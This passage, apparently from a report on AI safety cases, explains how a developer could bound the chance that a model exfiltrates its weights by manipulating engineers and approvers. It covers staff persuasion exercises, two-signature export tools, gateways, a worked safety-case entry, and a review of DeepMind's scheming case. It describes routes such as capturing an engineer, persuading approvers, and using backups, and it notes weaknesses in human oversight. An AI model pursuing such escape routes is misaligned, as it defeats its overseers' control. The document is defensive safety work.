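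Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They reject some later writers' reading of these arguments, that testing can never demonstrate a rate below about one in 10,000. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, but as tests get longer, doubts about whether the test itself is trustworthy matter more. With manipulation, a developer could easily run thousands of cheap trials on volunteers or simulated approvers and then have to explain why its own staff would behave the same way.

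Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Adding evidence from the design

A developer can supplement testing with proof. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can sometimes prove that a program won't produce a certain output unless two of its parts agree. An export tool could similarly release a file only after two people have signed with their own security keys. If a developer can prove that the tool works this way, testers don't need to spend exercises trying to get a file through it with one signature.

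The proof may contain an error, and it applies to a description of the tool, which may differ from the tool staff use. It also shows that two people signed the request but doesn't show whether they judged it well.

Technical limits help more when they don't depend on the approvers' judgement. Suppose a gateway will send weights only to a short, fixed list of company servers. If the gateway has no flaw, the weights can't leave by this route even when both approvers have signed. Littlewood and Strigini explain that careful checking of software is evidence about the chance that it is perfect, meaning free of faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. Take the 13.9% bound for the approvers and suppose there is a 1% chance that the gateway has a flaw. The chance that one request gets the weights out is then at most

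0.139 × 0.01 ≈ 0.14%.

Multiplying is easier to justify here than with two approvers, because a convincing story can't create a flaw in the gateway. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable design can reduce such an assessment to simple arithmetic. The total chance of success also stays at or below 1% however many requests the model makes, whereas the approvers alone would probably approve one eventually.

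The 1% is a judgement, however, and a company that is careless about approvals may also be careless about its gateway. The calculation is invalid if the model can edit the list of servers or the gateway's code. A simple gateway is easier to check, and Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting components low enough for engineers to analyse.

Limiting requests also helps. If the tool accepts only one export request a month, an attack that works 0.1% of the time would have about a 1.2% chance of succeeding within a year, compared with 63% over 1,000 attempts. But a 1.2% chance is still about 12,000 times the target of one in a million.

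Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant's designers must get any further safety they need from separate protections. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its approvers and never assume a lower failure rate than its exercises support.

### A worked entry

A safety-case entry for the weight-export rule might look like this. The numbers are invented.

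| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the model controls one engineer, a single export request gets the weights out less than 26% of the time. |
| Exercise | Over a year, planted engineers filed 20 requests to export a dummy file, using each of ten stories twice. The tool chose two of 20 approvers at random for each request. |
| Result | The dummy file never left. The first approver agreed to three requests, and the second refused all three. |
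| Bound | At 95% confidence, 13.9% if all 20 attempts were independent, or 26% if two requests with the same story count as one. The claim uses the higher figure. |
| Assumptions | The engineers were at least as persuasive as the model. The model had not influenced the approvers. Nobody had warned them. The weights can leave only through the export tool, which requires two signatures. |
| Withdraw the claim if | A dummy file gets out, a new model persuades more volunteers than the old one did, the approval tool changes, more than five approvers leave, someone finds another route or learns that the exercise leaked, or a year passes. |

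The result is much weaker evidence about the second approver than about the first, because only three requests reached the second. The second approver refused all three, but that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Testers would learn more about the second approver if the first were also working with them and passed requests on.

The claim is modest, but a developer can use it. If the target is one in a million per year and the model makes at most one request, the rest of the safety case has to show that the model has less than about a four-in-a-million chance per year of capturing an engineer who files such a request. Seeing that number might persuade the developer to build the gateway.

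None of the 20 exercises supports the assumption about persuasiveness, which needs a separate comparison on volunteers.

### How a reviewer might attack the entry

Outside reviewers can look for reasons a claim is wrong as well as check the evidence for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument.

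One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. To cause such harm, a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The premise is close to the harm-limiting claim, since both rely on colleagues and procedures to stop one bad actor. The reviewers found no case studies or other empirical evidence in DeepMind's paper for the premise, and looked for counter-examples.

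The reviewers found two cases, both accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Because neither was deliberate, they show that ordinary controls can miss a dangerous change, but not that a saboteur would get one through. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case alone casts doubt on DeepMind's premise, because the damage required no stealth.

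The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments against relying on a key part of the safety case. One argued that human oversight is a weak defence because AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically review, and because people tire of alerts and come to trust automated output. A reviewer might challenge the export entry by arguing that an engineer can get the weights out through a backup system without filing a request, which, if true, would make the 20 clean exercises irrelevant.

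Barrett and colleagues also asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective. For a run of exercises, however, the ratio is easy to calculate. Twenty failed attacks in a row are about seven times as likely if the true attack success rate is 1% as if it is 10%, but only 1.2 times as likely if it is 0.1% as if it is 1%. Twenty exercises can therefore help a developer rule out an approval chain that fails 10% of the time, but they barely help distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one.

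They also wanted DeepMind to say how long its case would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are working to give models many of the abilities that could undermine that case. The last row of the worked entry gives this information for the export rule.

### What developers have published

Public documents from two leading developers give little sign that they use staff exercises as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Its summary lists monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals as the safeguards. It gives no success rate for attempts to manipulate staff, and the rating is not a number, so it can't be compared with a yearly target. Staff exercises would have been natural evidence for the premise about human oversight in DeepMind's safety case, but the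 reviewers found no empirical evidence for that premise.

Anthropic disclosed an insider risk in a further report in August 2026, which is covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the usual filters, and that Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. That is a useful admission about hiring, but it doesn't show what an approver would do with a bad request.

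Developers may have run such exercises, or even cited them, without it appearing in these few documents. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and arranged for internal and some external reviewers to see the removed text. Results of staff exercises would be an obvious thing to withhold.

Developers could publish the numbers from these exercises without revealing what anyone said to the approvers. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic already publishes such numbers for attacks on its models, showing how the success rate changes as an attacker goes from one attempt to 200. A similar table for approval chains would give the number of exercises, the number of different stories used and how many attempts reached each stage.
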